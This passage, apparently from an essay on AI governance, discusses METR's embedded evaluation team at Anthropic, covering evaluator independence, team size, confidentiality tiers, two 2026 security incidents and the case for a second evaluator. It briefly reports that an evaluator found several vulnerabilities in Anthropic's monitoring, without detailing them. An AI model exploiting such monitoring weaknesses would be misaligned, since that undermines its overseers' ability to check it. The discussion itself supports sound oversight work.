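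METR's record is some evidence that depending on companies for access hasn't silenced it. In November it reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, while the company's chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Other evaluators may be less willing to annoy a company they depend on. Rules about individuals also help. Apollo Research, for example, excludes staff from evaluating an organisation in which they have a financial interest. A legal right to inspect would also protect the evaluator's access, which these rules don't.

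Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell argues that METR's team will spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. He also argues that banks, which Anthropic uses as a comparison, have larger teams of resident examiners who follow procedures established over decades. He considers the arrangement a real improvement but would treat its findings as those of a pilot.

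Krell is right that a small team can't vouch for everything it hasn't read. But a small team can still be useful. One METR employee found several vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring in three weeks. The size of the team matters a great deal when it finds nothing, but any problem it does find needs fixing, however much it left unread. Hiring more evaluators would help, particularly from different organisations. METR has worked with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so if it tends to overlook one kind of danger, it may overlook it at all five.

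Companies also fear that evaluators will leak their secrets, by accident or because hackers break in. In two incidents in 2026, attackers stole a METR key for using public models and later probed its public computer systems, though METR believes they got no sensitive information. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and limits who can see the most sensitive. Anthropic keeps model architecture from the embedded team because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it generally tries to share such details, with internal approval, when a risk assessment requires them.

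These precautions make mistakes harder to find. According to Clubic, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. If the team misreads a graph, neither the public nor most of the team's colleagues can notice. A second evaluator with the same access, working separately, could catch some of these errors without anything more becoming public. Anthropic's top tier allows for a second evaluator, but METR was its only member in October 2026.
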